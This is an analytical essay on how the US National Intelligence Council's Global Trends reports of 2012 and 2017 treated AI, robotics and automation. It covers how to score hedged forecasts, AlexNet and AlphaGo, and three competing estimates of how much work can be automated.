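# Artificial intelligence and automation in the US National Intelligence Council's Global Trends reports of 2012, 2017 and 2021

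## What the Global Trends reports are and how to read their claims

The National Intelligence Council (NIC) is the US intelligence body for long-range analysis. It serves under the Director of National Intelligence, and most of its work is secret. From 1997 to 2021 it also published *Global Trends*, an unclassified report issued roughly every four years on how the world might change over the next fifteen to twenty years. An eighth edition was due in 2025 but never appeared. Three editions came out while artificial intelligence (AI) was growing from a research specialty into a general technology. They were *Global Trends 2030: Alternative Worlds* (2012), *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress* (2017) and *Global Trends 2040: A More Contested World* (2021). The NIC wrote a good deal in these editions about robots, lost jobs and new weapons, but very little about AI escaping human control.

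The NIC writes for the president and senior policymakers, and it times each edition for a new or returning administration (The Washington Times, 2012). The 2012 report came out a month after Barack Obama's re-election, the 2017 report in the month of Donald Trump's inauguration, and the 2021 report two months after Joe Biden's inauguration. Gregory Treverton, who chaired the NIC in 2017, explained in that year's report that the secretive office publishes its work because secrets are little help in seeing more than a year or two ahead.

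For the 2012 report, whose principal author was Mathew Burrows, the NIC took a draft to experts in close to 20 countries and ran a public blog. It also consulted scientists at national laboratories and entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley about technology. A consultancy, Strategic Business Insights, advised it on technology in both 2012 and 2017. The 2017 report took two years and involved meetings with more than 2,500 people, as well as simulations in which teams of experts played the main international actors. In 2021 the NIC asked technology leaders before choosing AI as one of three technology areas to treat at length. The NIC had economic growth modelled by computer in 2012, but its claims about technology seem to rest mainly on the judgment of the people it consulted.

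The NIC attaches two disclaimers to *Global Trends*. First, it does not claim to predict the future. The 2012 report calls that "an impossible feat" and instead offers a framework for thinking about possible futures. Second, the 2017 and 2021 reports both state that their judgments are the NIC's own and not "the official coordinated view of the US Intelligence Community". By contrast, the NIC describes its National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal assessments for senior officials, as views of the entire intelligence community, in a passage that appears in The Nation's *Delusions of the US Intelligence Apparatus*. A sentence about AI in the 2017 or 2021 report is therefore evidence of what the NIC's analysts thought and does not commit the CIA or the White House to that view.

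The Global Trends reports contain predictions, despite the disclaimer in the preface. In the 2012 report, the NIC wrote that by 2030 no country will be a hegemonic power and Asia will have surpassed North America and Europe combined in global power. The NIC also commissioned a review of how its earlier editions had turned out, which would make little sense if they contained no predictions.

### Megatrends, game-changers, scenarios and black swans

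In 2012 the NIC sorted its material by how certain it was. Megatrends were developments that it expected under any scenario and called "virtually certain". It named four: individual empowerment, the diffusion of power, demographic change, and growing demand for food, water and energy. Game-changers were important variables whose course was much less certain. New technology was one of six, and the NIC asked whether breakthroughs would come in time to raise productivity and relieve the strains of population growth, urbanization and climate change.

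The 2021 report rearranges the scheme. It starts from four structural forces (demographics, environment, economics and technology), which are broad conditions that set the bounds of the future. The NIC picked them partly because it could offer projections about them "with a reasonable degree of confidence". It had thus moved technology from the uncertain factors to the more certain ones, although it still wrote in the technology chapter that advances come in unpredictable ways.

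A scenario is a short story of one possible future. The NIC offers scenarios to stimulate planning and gives them no probability. The 2012 report has four, the 2017 report three and the 2021 report five. The NIC expected the real future to mix elements of all four 2012 scenarios. The 2017 report also contains imaginary news stories that illustrate sudden breaks in a trend. Neither the scenarios nor the news stories become false when events turn out differently, and it is a mistake to quote a line from either as an NIC forecast.

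Black swans are discrete events that would cause large-scale disruption. The 2012 list has eight entries, including a severe pandemic, a collapse of the European Union and a solar storm that knocks out the electric grid. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Philip Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who measures the accuracy of expert forecasts, found the entries too familiar to be black swans and called them "grayish swans". He thought any informed group would have come up with much the same list. He also noted that whoever draws up such a list stops caring about false alarms. An event's inclusion therefore shows that the NIC considered it damaging and conceivable, but is almost no guide to how likely the NIC thought it was.

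### Terms for AI

The 2017 report's glossary has entries for populism and nativism but none for AI or automation. Here, automation means the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. The 2021 report defines AI as the demonstration of cognition and creative problem solving by machines. The NIC divided AI into narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task, such as recognising faces, and the NIC's examples include older technologies such as antilock brakes and aircraft autopilots. AGI is a system that matches or exceeds human understanding and learning across most tasks.

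Large language models do not fit neatly into the division between narrow AI and AGI. They are trained to predict text, and can then write, program, reason and act as agents. They are not built for one task, so "narrow" is a poor description even for people who would not call them AGI.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's prospects. The NIC used this term more loosely in 2021, for threats that "could damage life on a global scale". A nuclear war from which humanity later recovered would meet the NIC's definition but might not meet the stricter one.

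### The review of the first four editions

Before starting on the 2012 report, the NIC commissioned an academic study of the four previous editions, and it printed the main findings at the front of the new report. The reviewers thought the NIC had got the direction of major changes right, with China rising and Russia declining. But China's power had grown faster than each edition led readers to expect, and the four together left "a strong impression" of a tendency to underestimate rates of change. The reviewers also asked for more attention to crises, ideology, and second- and third-order consequences. They felt that even the word "trends" in the title suggested more continuity than change.

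This is useful, but it is an impression from reading rather than a count of hits and misses, and the only example the NIC printed with it concerns China's power, not technology. Other errors in the early editions run the opposite way. The Washington Times recalled that in 1997 the NIC expected North Korea to be transformed within fifteen years, which badly overestimated change, and that *Global Trends 2015* forecast a return to the world economic growth rates of the 1960s. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that such reports tend to treat current conventional wisdom as a blueprint for the long term. That would account for errors in both directions. If the NIC did the same with AI, it would probably get the direction right wherever a trend was already visible, and underestimate the pace of anything that sped up after publication.

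### Checking a hedged claim years later

Three months before the 2012 report, Horowitz and Tetlock urged the NIC in *Foreign Policy* to attach explicit, testable probabilities to possible futures. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) carries an extract from their article. They doubted that anyone could do much better than chance at a range of fifteen to twenty years, but thought that even small gains would be worth having. Among their examples, the NIC's 1997 prediction that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010 is easy to check, whereas people could argue indefinitely about whether its later prediction of global multipolarity by 2025 came true. The foundation Open Philanthropy ran into the same difficulty in its study *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, which notes that vague phrasing can make a forecast impossible to judge afterwards.

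*Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a reply on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, questioned whether forecasts should be judged by their accuracy. It pointed out that policymakers may act on a forecast and so prevent what it describes, which makes a successful warning look like a mistake. This is a fair objection to scoring forecasts of war or famine, but it has less force for the pace of robotics or machine learning, which a government report was unlikely to alter much. The reply also suggested that such exercises reveal more about the present than about the future, which is a good reason to read them even where they cannot be scored.

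The NIC continued to hedge its claims in words. A reader can still check a hedged sentence by identifying the event, the date and the strength of the verb. The event has to be something that an observer could recognise. The sentence often gives no date, and the reader then has to use the report's horizon, which is 2030 for the 2012 report, about 2035 for the 2017 report and 2040 for the 2021 report. The 2035 horizon is the least firm, because the NIC deliberately dropped the year from the title in 2017, saying that it conveyed "a false precision". None of these dates has passed as of December 2026. A claim about 2030 may already have come true, or it may be well ahead of schedule or far behind, but it cannot yet have failed unless the event has become impossible.

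The verb is the hardest part of a forecast to interpret, because people read different odds into the same expression of likelihood. Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, described an example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 the board wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a senior reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. He proposed a fixed scale to match such phrases to odds. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), contains an official one.

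| Wording | Kent | ODNI |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | about 93%, give or take 6 | 95–99% |
| likely, probable | about 75%, give or take 12 | 55–80% |
| chances about even | about 50%, give or take 10 | 45–55% |
| unlikely, improbable | about 30%, give or take 10 | 20–45% |
| could, may, might | no odds | not on the scale |

The directive is later than the 2012 report, so it is only a rough guide to what the NIC meant by "likely" that year. It is a fairer standard for the 2017 and 2021 reports. Neither scale includes "will" on its own. Kent stated certainties flatly, as facts, so a reader may take "will" as a claim of certainty and count a single failure against it.

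Claims that something "is likely to" happen have to be judged differently, as a batch. On the official scale, between a fifth and nearly half of the developments that analysts call likely should fail to happen, so one failure proves little. If the NIC calls twenty developments likely, between 11 and 16 of them should happen. Only five would mean the NIC was overconfident, while all twenty happening would suggest that it had hedged too much.

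There is hardly anything to count in claims that use "could". Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" and related words such as "could" for important matters that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they cannot estimate. He added that "could" can also describe a capability, as in the statement that the Soviets could build a certain radar, whether or not they mean to.

For example, the NIC wrote in its 2012 report that many of the building blocks for highly disruptive robotic systems "could be in place by 2030", and that such robotics "could eliminate the need for human labor entirely in some manufacturing environments". Because of the word "some", one kind of factory would be enough to satisfy the claim, but "entirely" rules out a plant where technicians still clear jams. The claim leaves open whether a repair crew on call counts as human labour, and anyone checking it should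 settle that before looking at the evidence. The date applies to the building blocks, not to the factory without workers, so on a strict reading the factory might come later than 2030.

The claim uses "could" twice, with one possibility depending on the other. But in a summary table on the next page, in a column headed "Potential for 2030", the NIC wrote that robotics "will eliminate human labor in some applications". "Will" is much stronger than "could", but the predicted change is much smaller, because an "application" may be a single task such as welding a seam, and robots were already doing many such tasks.

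If a commercial plant runs ordinary shifts before the end of 2030 with nobody on the floor and no need for anybody, that would confirm both the "could" sentence and the "will" sentence. If no such plant exists by then, the "will" sentence could still be true only on its weaker reading. The "could" sentence could still be true as well, because many possible things never happen, and refuting it would require showing that such a plant was never feasible.

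A "could" claim can therefore be informative or uninformative, but hardly false. It is informative if it alerted readers to something important they would otherwise have left out of their plans; Kent warned that a long string of trivial possibilities only dulls readers' attention. The sentence about unstaffed factories is fairly uninformative by that test. The NIC itself counted over 1.2 million industrial robots at work in 2012, and few readers would have denied that some factory might do without people by 2030. The next clause is more informative because it raised the prospect of total automation becoming cheaper than outsourcing to developing countries. That gave governments in Asia or Africa whose plans depended on low factory wages something specific to worry about.

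## 2012: robots, driverless vehicles and big data in Global Trends 2030

The sentence about factories without workers comes from the 2012 report's chapter on new technology, the fifth of its six game-changers. Christopher Kojm, then the NIC's chairman, called the fuller treatment of disruptive technologies one of that edition's innovations. His staff consulted the national laboratories, Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and NASA scientists for it.

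The chapter covers four arenas: information technology; automation and manufacturing; resources such as food, water and energy; and health. The NIC brought up AI under information technology, as a possible remedy for a problem with data, rather than as an arena of its own.

### AI as a way to manage data

The NIC expected computer processing and storage to become almost free. Companies and governments were already collecting data much faster than they were learning to use it. The NIC hoped that AI, better ways of displaying data and better management would together bring people the right information at the right time without swamping them. It was unsure "how rapidly, or even whether" this would happen.

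In this passage, AI finds information for people, who then decide what to do. The NIC saw danger in the data and in how whoever held them might misuse a tool that works. It thought that citizens of rich countries might fear an Orwellian surveillance state and press their governments to restrict or dismantle large data systems.

The doubt about AI was reasonable in 2012, but it means the passage cannot be scored as right or wrong. The passage was also easy to overlook. *Reflections on Global Trends 2030* (2014), a sympathetic commentary, gives examples of each of the four groups of technologies. Its examples for information technology range from cheap storage and social media to surveillance and urban planning, but do not include AI.

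### Robots and factory jobs

The second arena covers 3D printing and robotics, about which the NIC made more definite claims. Besides the 1.2 million industrial robots, it pointed to machines that vacuumed living rooms, carried supplies around hospitals and served with the US military. It saw cost as one obstacle to wider use, since many robots were too expensive for the firms that might have wanted them. Outside industry, it considered the main barrier to be the robots' limited intelligence. They were poor at interpreting their surroundings, handling unexpected events and interacting with people.

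Factories largely avoid this second obstacle. Engineers can arrange a production line so that the same part arrives in the same position every few seconds, and a robot can then repeat one precise movement without understanding anything. They cannot arrange a kitchen or a hospital ward that way. The NIC could therefore imagine total automation in some factories by 2030 while expecting much less of robots that care for the sick and elderly. It thought care robots would become more autonomous but would perform only specialised functions, such as supporting a surgeon or helping with particular daily tasks.

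The NIC wrote that care robots "will" be limited in this way, which makes this one of the easier claims to check. If hospitals or families are using a general-purpose care robot by 2030, the NIC was wrong. Like its forecasts for all other robots outside factories, the claim assumed that machine intelligence would improve only modestly, but the NIC did not discuss how it might improve.

The NIC warned that automation, like outsourcing, could make more low- and semi-skilled manufacturing workers in developed economies redundant and so worsen inequality. Robots might also replace some manual workers in poorer countries, in sectors such as electronics, and hold down wages there. But the NIC also expected ageing to leave both rich and developing countries short of workers, and demand for skilled and unskilled labour to drive migration. The two forecasts are compatible, because a country can lack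 nurses while it lays off machinists. Together, though, they make it hard to tell whether the NIC thought the larger problem in 2030 would be a shortage of jobs, which automation would worsen, or a shortage of workers, which it would ease.

The NIC added that any transition "may be relatively slow", without saying relative to what or giving a date. This fits poorly with the report's introduction, from which *Reflections on Global Trends 2030* quotes the prediction that "the rate of change will accelerate in the future". Factories might well change slowly while the rest of the world speeds up, because machinery lasts for decades and a firm that has just paid for one production line will not quickly buy another. But the academic reviewers had just told the NIC that it tended to underestimate rates of change, so a reader might have expected it to explain why automation would be an exception.

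On 1 July 2012, while the National Intelligence Council was still drafting Global Trends 2030, the political scientist Steve Weber opened a week of discussion on its public blog. The council had asked how robotics would change employment in manufacturing and whether a new "unemployable underclass" would appear. Weber thought the question needed to be "expanded and made much more ambitious". He wrote that anyone who had recently visited a car plant or steel mill knew that robotics had already arrived and that employment there had changed.

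He objected mainly to the focus on manufacturing, which made up less than 15 percent of the US economy and around 20 percent of the world's. He saw no reason to expect either share to rise, and he asked whether factory employment could approach zero by 2030 in rich countries, middle-income countries and possibly even poor ones. He argued that the biggest productivity gains would come from automating services, and asked how soon the question would shift to them. He also suspected that over the next decade sensors and data would do more than robots to make factories efficient, because computation was easier than robotics and just measuring a production process exposed a lot of waste.

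Weber questioned the conventional wisdom that education would protect people. He accepted that educated Americans were less likely to be stuck in badly paid work. But he argued that the return on a degree had been falling for twenty years, and that cheap online learning would soon produce many more educated job seekers around the world. He asked where the threshold of the underclass would be then.

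He called these provocations and offered no estimates. But he was asking about the right part of the economy, because most people in rich countries work in services, and the large language models of the 2020s work with text and code rather than physical goods. In the finished report, the NIC mentioned service robots for jobs such as cleaning and maintenance, but it still expected factory workers to be the ones made redundant.

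Like Weber, the blog Fabius Maximus (2012) looked beyond the factory. On 5 December 2012, days before the report came out, it predicted that the next wave of automation would hit manufacturing and "the far larger population of service workers". It called this a greater problem than the weak recovery in employment after the financial crisis. The blog was commenting on someone else's post on the same theme, so several writers were already discussing the idea by the end of 2012.

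### Driverless vehicles, drones and soldiers

The NIC treated remotely operated and autonomous vehicles together. In civilian use, it thought self-driving cars could reduce congestion and accidents and let commuters work while traveling. Cheap drones with cameras could survey land for minerals, help farmers and inspect remote power lines.

The NIC expected armed forces to use more robots in dangerous places, which would put fewer soldiers at risk and reduce the number needed for some operations. It expected drones to do more surveillance and to help control borders. It also warned that terrorists could use civilian drones to deliver explosives or unconventional weapons.

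The warning about terrorists fits one of the report's broadest claims, that individuals and small groups would gain means of large-scale violence that only states had possessed, such as precision-strike weapons, cyber tools and biological weapons. The NIC called this a "tectonic shift". A hobby drone with a grenade attached is about the cheapest precision weapon, and both armies and insurgents have since used such drones widely. The NIC did not need a view about AI to notice that the technology was becoming cheap and that nobody could restrict it to governments.

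In most of these military claims, the machine takes over the soldier's exposure to danger and leaves the decisions to people. Nor did the NIC see robots as a field of rivalry between great powers. In its chapter on conflict it described five military competitions that would probably shape future wars:

- the US ability to project air and naval forces against China's ability to keep them out
- US efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons against Russian efforts to expand it
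- the pursuit of superior information against attempts to deny it
- regular against irregular warfare
- missile defence against missile attack

AI could matter to several of these competitions, particularly the third, since an army with superior information still has to interpret it. The NIC defined that competition as one over gathering information and using it to find targets, guide weapons and command forces. It did not consider which side would have better software for interpreting sensor data.

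### Machines in the scenarios and black swans

Forecasters can use scenarios to explore developments they consider important but uncertain. The NIC explored several political questions this way in its four scenarios, but not AI.

In the Stalled Engines scenario, the most plausible worst case, the United States turns inward, globalization stalls and the risk of war between states rises. In Fusion, the most plausible best case, China and the United States cooperate and other countries join them. New technology helps this richer world stay ahead of shortages, but it results from the cooperation rather than causing it.

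The Gini-Out-of-the-Bottle scenario is named after the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. In the NIC's outline, some countries become big winners while others fail, inequality and social tensions grow within countries, and the United States is no longer the "global policeman". Automation would have fit this scenario, since the NIC expected it to worsen inequality at home, but the outline doesn't mention it.

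Technology has its largest role in the Nonstate World scenario, where new technologies allow businesses, charities, universities, cities and rich individuals to take the lead on global problems while national governments lose influence. These groups decide how to use the power that technology gives them. None of the four scenarios includes machines that pursue their own goals, or rapid progress in AI that changes the course of events.

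The same is true of the eight black swans:

- a severe pandemic
- much more rapid climate change
- a collapse of the euro or the European Union
- a democratic or collapsed China
- a reformed Iran
- nuclear war, or an attack with weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons
- solar storms that disable satellites and the electric grid
- US disengagement from the world

The NIC thought that all the listed events would have negative effects except a democratic China and a reformed Iran. No entry concerns AI. The cyber attack comes closest, but the NIC had human attackers in mind. Since an event's inclusion in the list is little indication of its likelihood, leaving AI out does not prove that the NIC considered a sudden advance in AI improbable. More likely, nobody involved thought of such an advance as an event that could happen suddenly.

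### AlexNet and learning from data

While the NIC was finishing the report, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, produced evidence against its assumption about machine intelligence. They entered an annual image-recognition contest based on ImageNet, a collection of millions of hand-labelled photographs. Each program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. It could make five guesses for each picture, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

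The Toronto entry, which became known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up and 25.8 percent for the 2011 winner. AlexNet cut the previous year's winning error rate by about two-fifths, while the best of the other teams made no progress.

AlexNet was a neural network, which is a program made of many simple connected units. It had 650,000 units, and 60 million adjustable numbers determined how strongly they influenced one another. Earlier entrants had mostly designed by hand the features that their programs looked for, such as particular patterns of edges, and had then trained a fairly simple program to sort pictures by those features. The Toronto team let the network find its own features. Training worked roughly as follows:

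1. The numbers start out random, so the network's first guesses are worthless.
2. The network receives a labelled photograph and guesses what it shows.
3. The training program compares the guess with the label and calculates how a small change in each of the 60 million numbers would affect the error.
4. It adjusts all of the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
5. It repeats this with about 1.2 million photographs, going through the whole set many times.

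By the end, some units respond to edges and patches of colour, and units further along respond to more complicated shapes. Nobody programmed these responses. The training took the team about a week on two graphics cards of the kind sold for video games.

As long as people had to work out what a machine should look for, each new ability required new ideas and years of engineering, so it was reasonable to expect robots to remain unintelligent for a long time. With AlexNet's approach, a developer could improve a system by giving it more examples, a larger network and more computing power, and could apply the same procedure to speech or a car's camera images by changing the examples. The NIC itself expected data and computing to become abundant and almost free.

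The NIC's chapter contained much of the relevant evidence, but in two different places. It described the flood of data as a burden that AI might one day relieve in its discussion of information technology, and robots as held back by their lack of intelligence in its discussion of automation. AlexNet showed that large amounts of data could be used to reduce that lack of intelligence.

A single contest could not show how far this would go. Naming the object in a photograph is much easier than picking it up, and the contest allowed five guesses per image, while a robot handing out medicine has to be right the first time. AlexNet could not plan, act or hold a conversation. Of the three weaknesses the NIC had listed, it made real progress on understanding the surroundings, but none on coping with unexpected events or dealing with people. In 2012 this was enough to cast doubt on the NIC's assumption,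 but not to refute it.

### Whether the NIC could have known

It would be unreasonable to blame the NIC's foreign-policy staff for missing the Toronto team's result. Weber was already discussing a draft on the NIC's blog at the beginning of July, and the team's entry dates from 30 September. Kojm's opening letter gives visitor figures for the blog as of mid-October, so the NIC was still working on the text after the contest. But the result was news mainly to specialists in computer vision, and the team presented its paper at a conference only in early December, within days of the report's publication.

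In June 2012 newspapers reported that a neural network at Google had learned to recognise cats from unlabelled stills of YouTube videos. Large technology companies were also beginning to use neural networks for speech recognition. The NIC was consulting people in Silicon Valley, where some engineers could have told it that learning from data was suddenly working better.

In 2012, an informed observer could see computers doing skilled work and still think AI was far off. Top Trends' *A computer walks into a bar…* (2012), a blog post from that June, recalls that John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956 for something he expected within ten years. More than fifty years later, according to the post, AI "still seems a very long way off", at least by the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. But the post also points out that computers were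 already flying planes, driving cars and trading shares, and raises the possibility that the Turing test was the wrong measure.

The gap does not seem to have troubled the report's admirers either. Defense Media Network, a trade publication, wrote that the NIC forecasts global trends "extraordinarily well", and *Reflections on Global Trends 2030* treated technology as the force speeding up the report's main trends. Neither is strong evidence of how specialists received the technology chapter, because Defense Media Network was praising the report as a whole and *Reflections* appeared more than a year later.

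A fairer criticism is that the NIC said it did not know how quickly AI would improve, but then based its forecasts for robots on slow improvement without considering the alternative. It included solar storms among its black swans without having to argue that one was likely by 2030, and it could have done the same with a sudden advance in machine learning.

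## 2017: lost jobs and remote warfare in Paradox of Progress

The National Intelligence Council's 2012 report had mentioned AI as a possible way to manage data. Paradox of Progress, published in January 2017, included AI in its one-page summary of seven global trends. Under technology, it warned that automation and AI "threaten to change industries faster than economies can adjust", which might put people out of work and limit the usual route by which poor countries develop.

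The NIC also changed its view of whose jobs were at risk. In 2012 it had worried about low- and semi-skilled factory workers. By 2017 it saw a threat to "vast swaths of current jobs up and down the socioeconomic ladder", including white-collar services. Writing on the NIC's blog in 2012, Steve Weber had urged it to look beyond the factory. The NIC thanked him in the 2017 report as one of three people who had helped it sharpen its thinking early on, but did not credit him with this idea.

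### AlphaGo

The technology had changed too. In March 2016, while the NIC was preparing its report, a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one at the board game Go. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, developed the program. Chess computers had beaten the world champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves and judging the results with rules that programmers wrote. Go has far more possible moves, and nobody had managed to write good rules for judging a position. DeepMind's team had the program learn that judgment instead:

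1. A neural network studied about 30 million positions from games between strong human players and learned to predict the next move.
2. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and the training program strengthened the moves that led to wins.
3. A separate network learned from such games to estimate which side would win from a given position.
4. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead, using one network to pick moves worth considering and the other to judge where they led.

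AlphaGo used the same kind of network that AlexNet had used to label photographs, but used it to choose moves whose results might not appear until a hundred moves later. Machine learning could now be used for planning, at least within a game. Go has fixed rules, players can see the whole board, and a program can easily practise millions of times, all advantages that a robot in a hospital lacks. Still, the match made it much harder to assume, as the NIC had in 2012, that machine intelligence would improve only modestly.

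### Jobs, taxes and factories in poor countries

The NIC wrote that automation would reach office work because developers were learning to break jobs down into components that software could handle. It also pointed to rapidly growing investment in AI and rising sales of robots. Its technology annex said that self-driving vehicles "will eliminate the need for truck, taxi, and other mass-transit drivers", and called this likely to be the most dramatic near-term example. The claim about drivers is specific and unhedged, but it gives no date beyond "near-term".

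The NIC also described an effect on public finances that it had not mentioned in 2012. If technology replaces workers and holds down wages, revenue from personal income tax will grow more slowly than the economy, or even shrink after inflation. Suppose a country produces 100 units of income, of which 60 go to wages, and taxes wages at 20 percent. It collects 12 units, or 12 percent of the economy. If automation raises total income to 110 units but wages stay at 60, the government still collects 12 units, which is now about 11 percent of the economy. Meanwhile, an ageing population needs more pensions and health care. The NIC thought such governments might turn to value-added tax, which falls on spending whether the money comes from wages or from profits.

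The tax claim depends on wages falling relative to other income over a long period. It would not hold if displaced workers soon found equally well-paid jobs. A government could also replace the lost revenue by taxing profits more heavily, although companies can move profits abroad more easily than most workers can move.

Simple manufacturing, such as sewing clothes or assembling electronics, has given poor countries with few skilled people and little capital a route out of poverty by moving workers off farms and into better-paid jobs. The NIC was worried because it expected automation and AI to leave this kind of factory needing ever fewer unskilled workers. It also expected most of the 850 million people reaching working age between 2015 and 2035 to live in South Asia and Africa, where education levels were among the lowest. It quoted an estimate that India alone would need as many as 10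 million new jobs a year.

In the technology annex, the NIC described how automation could harm poor countries even if they bought no robots. A company puts a factory in a distant low-wage country when the saving on wages exceeds the cost of shipping. Automation and 3D printing reduce the number of workers needed per product, so the saving on wages shrinks while the cost of shipping stays the same. At some point it becomes cheaper to produce near the customer. The NIC had raised this possibility in 2012, in a clause about robots becoming cheaper than outsourcing.

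*Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), by the economist Dani Rodrik, gave independent evidence that the route was already narrowing. It found that developing countries were reaching their peak share of factory employment at lower incomes than the early industrialisers had. But Rodrik attributed much of this to trade and competition from established exporters, so a shrinking factory workforce in Africa, for example, would not by itself confirm the NIC's claim about AI.

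### The contrary view in the economics annex

More than 170 pages after its warning about vast swaths of jobs, the NIC included a box headed "Fears Despite a Positive History", which compared recent forecasts of job losses to anxieties that economists and workers have expressed since the nineteenth century. The NIC cited an unnamed study that said automation and AI could replace 45 percent of the activities people are paid to perform. It allowed for short-term dislocation in some sectors, but concluded that "fears of widespread displacement have proven unfounded". It still worried that frightened governments would slow the use of new technology and lose some of the gains.

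The easiest way to reconcile the two passages is to distinguish current jobs from the total number of jobs. Machines eliminated most farm work in rich countries during the twentieth century, yet far more people had jobs at the end of it. Vast swaths of today's jobs could also disappear without mass unemployment. The NIC described this pattern elsewhere in the annexes, writing that technological change has historically reduced employment at first and then created more and better jobs.

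This reading does not support the claim about taxes, however, because if new and better jobs replace the old ones, wages recover and so does the revenue from taxing them. The main report's claim therefore depends on a lasting loss for workers, which the box says there is no good reason to expect. "Have proven" also refers to the past. The record since the nineteenth century is evidence, but it cannot refute a forecast that the next twenty years will be different, and the NIC gave a reason why they might be. Its technology annex said that the faster pace of change was straining schools and regulators, so workers might not have time to adapt.

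Productivity, which is output per worker or per hour, raises a further difficulty. If machines take over much of the work and the economy produces as much as before, productivity has to rise sharply. Yet the NIC wrote in the economics annex that gains from technology in rich countries "may be modest or take longer to realize", and reported that experts disagreed on whether a productivity revolution was coming. Large job losses and weak productivity growth can occur together, for example if displaced office workers end up in low-paid services where each of them produces little. The NIC did not make this argument, so the report contains two fairly different economic futures.

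The NIC described its annexes as building blocks for the main report, so the two should agree. The NIC may have failed to reconcile the work of different contributors. A busy official was much more likely to read the alarming sentence on page 14 than the reassuring one on page 189.

### Three estimates of automatable work

The NIC did not name the study behind its 45 percent figure, but the number and the wording match an article from the consultancy McKinsey. Two other estimates, 47 percent and 9 percent, were also in wide circulation when the report came out. Each of the three was calculated using a different way of counting.

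The highest figure came from two researchers at Oxford, an economist and a specialist in machine learning. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. They worked with 702 occupations:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They asked whether computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks, given enough data.
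2. They described every occupation by nine characteristics that they thought made automation difficult, such as manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. The scores came from a US government database of occupations.
3. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on the 70 labelled occupations. This is a statistical method that estimates the probability that a new case belongs in a category from its resemblance to known cases.
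4. They applied it to all 702 occupations and added up the employment in those with a probability above 70 percent.

The 47 percent is therefore the share of workers in occupations above that line. Frey and Osborne thought that machines might become able to do this work within "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, a point newspapers often left out. That number also depends on wages, the price of the machines, regulation and how customers react.

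In *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*, Chui, Manyika and Miremadi (2015) of McKinsey argued that a focus on occupations is misleading. They divided US work into about 2,000 activities and judged which human capabilities each required and whether existing technology could supply them. They found that this technology could automate as much as 45 percent of activities. Fewer than 5 percent of occupations could be fully automated, but about 60 percent could have at least 30 percent of their activities automated. McKinsey Global Institute's *Automation potential and wages for US jobs* (2016) presents the underlying data, which cover more than 750 occupations and include estimates of the percentage of working time that technology could take over.

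The NIC slightly misdescribed the study by writing that it "projects" the replacement of 45 percent of activities. Chui and colleagues measured what technology could already do if companies adapted it, and gave no date by which companies would. They also calculated that another 13 percent of activities could be automated if software understood language as well as a median person, which was still hypothetical in 2015.

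The low figure came from Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. For example, Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but in survey data about three-quarters of these clerks did some group work or had face-to-face contact. Arntz and her co-authors used an international survey in which workers reported their tasks. They assigned each American respondent Frey and Osborne's probability for that person's occupation, estimated how the probability varied with the reported tasks, and used that relationship to calculate a new probability for each worker. Only 9 percent of US workers had a new probability above 70 percent, and the average share across 21 countries was also 9 percent.

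The 9 percent estimate therefore starts from the same expert judgments as the 47 percent estimate. Arntz and her co-authors counted differently from the Oxford researchers but were no more sceptical about technology.

For example, in a hypothetical economy of 50 bookkeepers and 50 carers, everyone works 40 hours a week. Machines can keep records but cannot deal with clients or patients.

- Ten bookkeepers spend all 40 hours on records.
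- Forty bookkeepers spend 26 hours on records and 14 with clients.
- Each carer spends 8 hours on records and 32 with patients.

The average bookkeeper spends 72 percent of the week on records, since the ten specialists pull the average up from 65 percent. The average carer spends 20 percent. With a cut-off of 70 percent, the same hours give these results:

| What is counted | Closest study | Rule | Result |
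|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Frey and Osborne | Count everyone in an occupation whose average is at least 70% | 50 of 100 workers |
| Activities | Chui and colleagues | Count the hours that machines can do | 46% of hours |
| Individual jobs | Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn | Count each worker whose own share is at least 70% | 10 of 100 workers |

The example is simpler than the studies, which used statistical probabilities rather than timesheets, but it shows how they could reach different figures without any of them being wrong about the technology. It also shows how much the low figure depends on the cut-off. Lowering it from 70 to 60 percent would add the forty bookkeepers who see clients, and the result for individual jobs would rise from 10 to 50.

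The actual 9 percent has a similar weakness. A fitted statistical model usually predicts values closer to the average than the real ones, so it places fewer people above any high cut-off. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini repeated the exercise for the OECD in 2018, using more detailed data on occupations and covering 32 countries, and found 14 percent.

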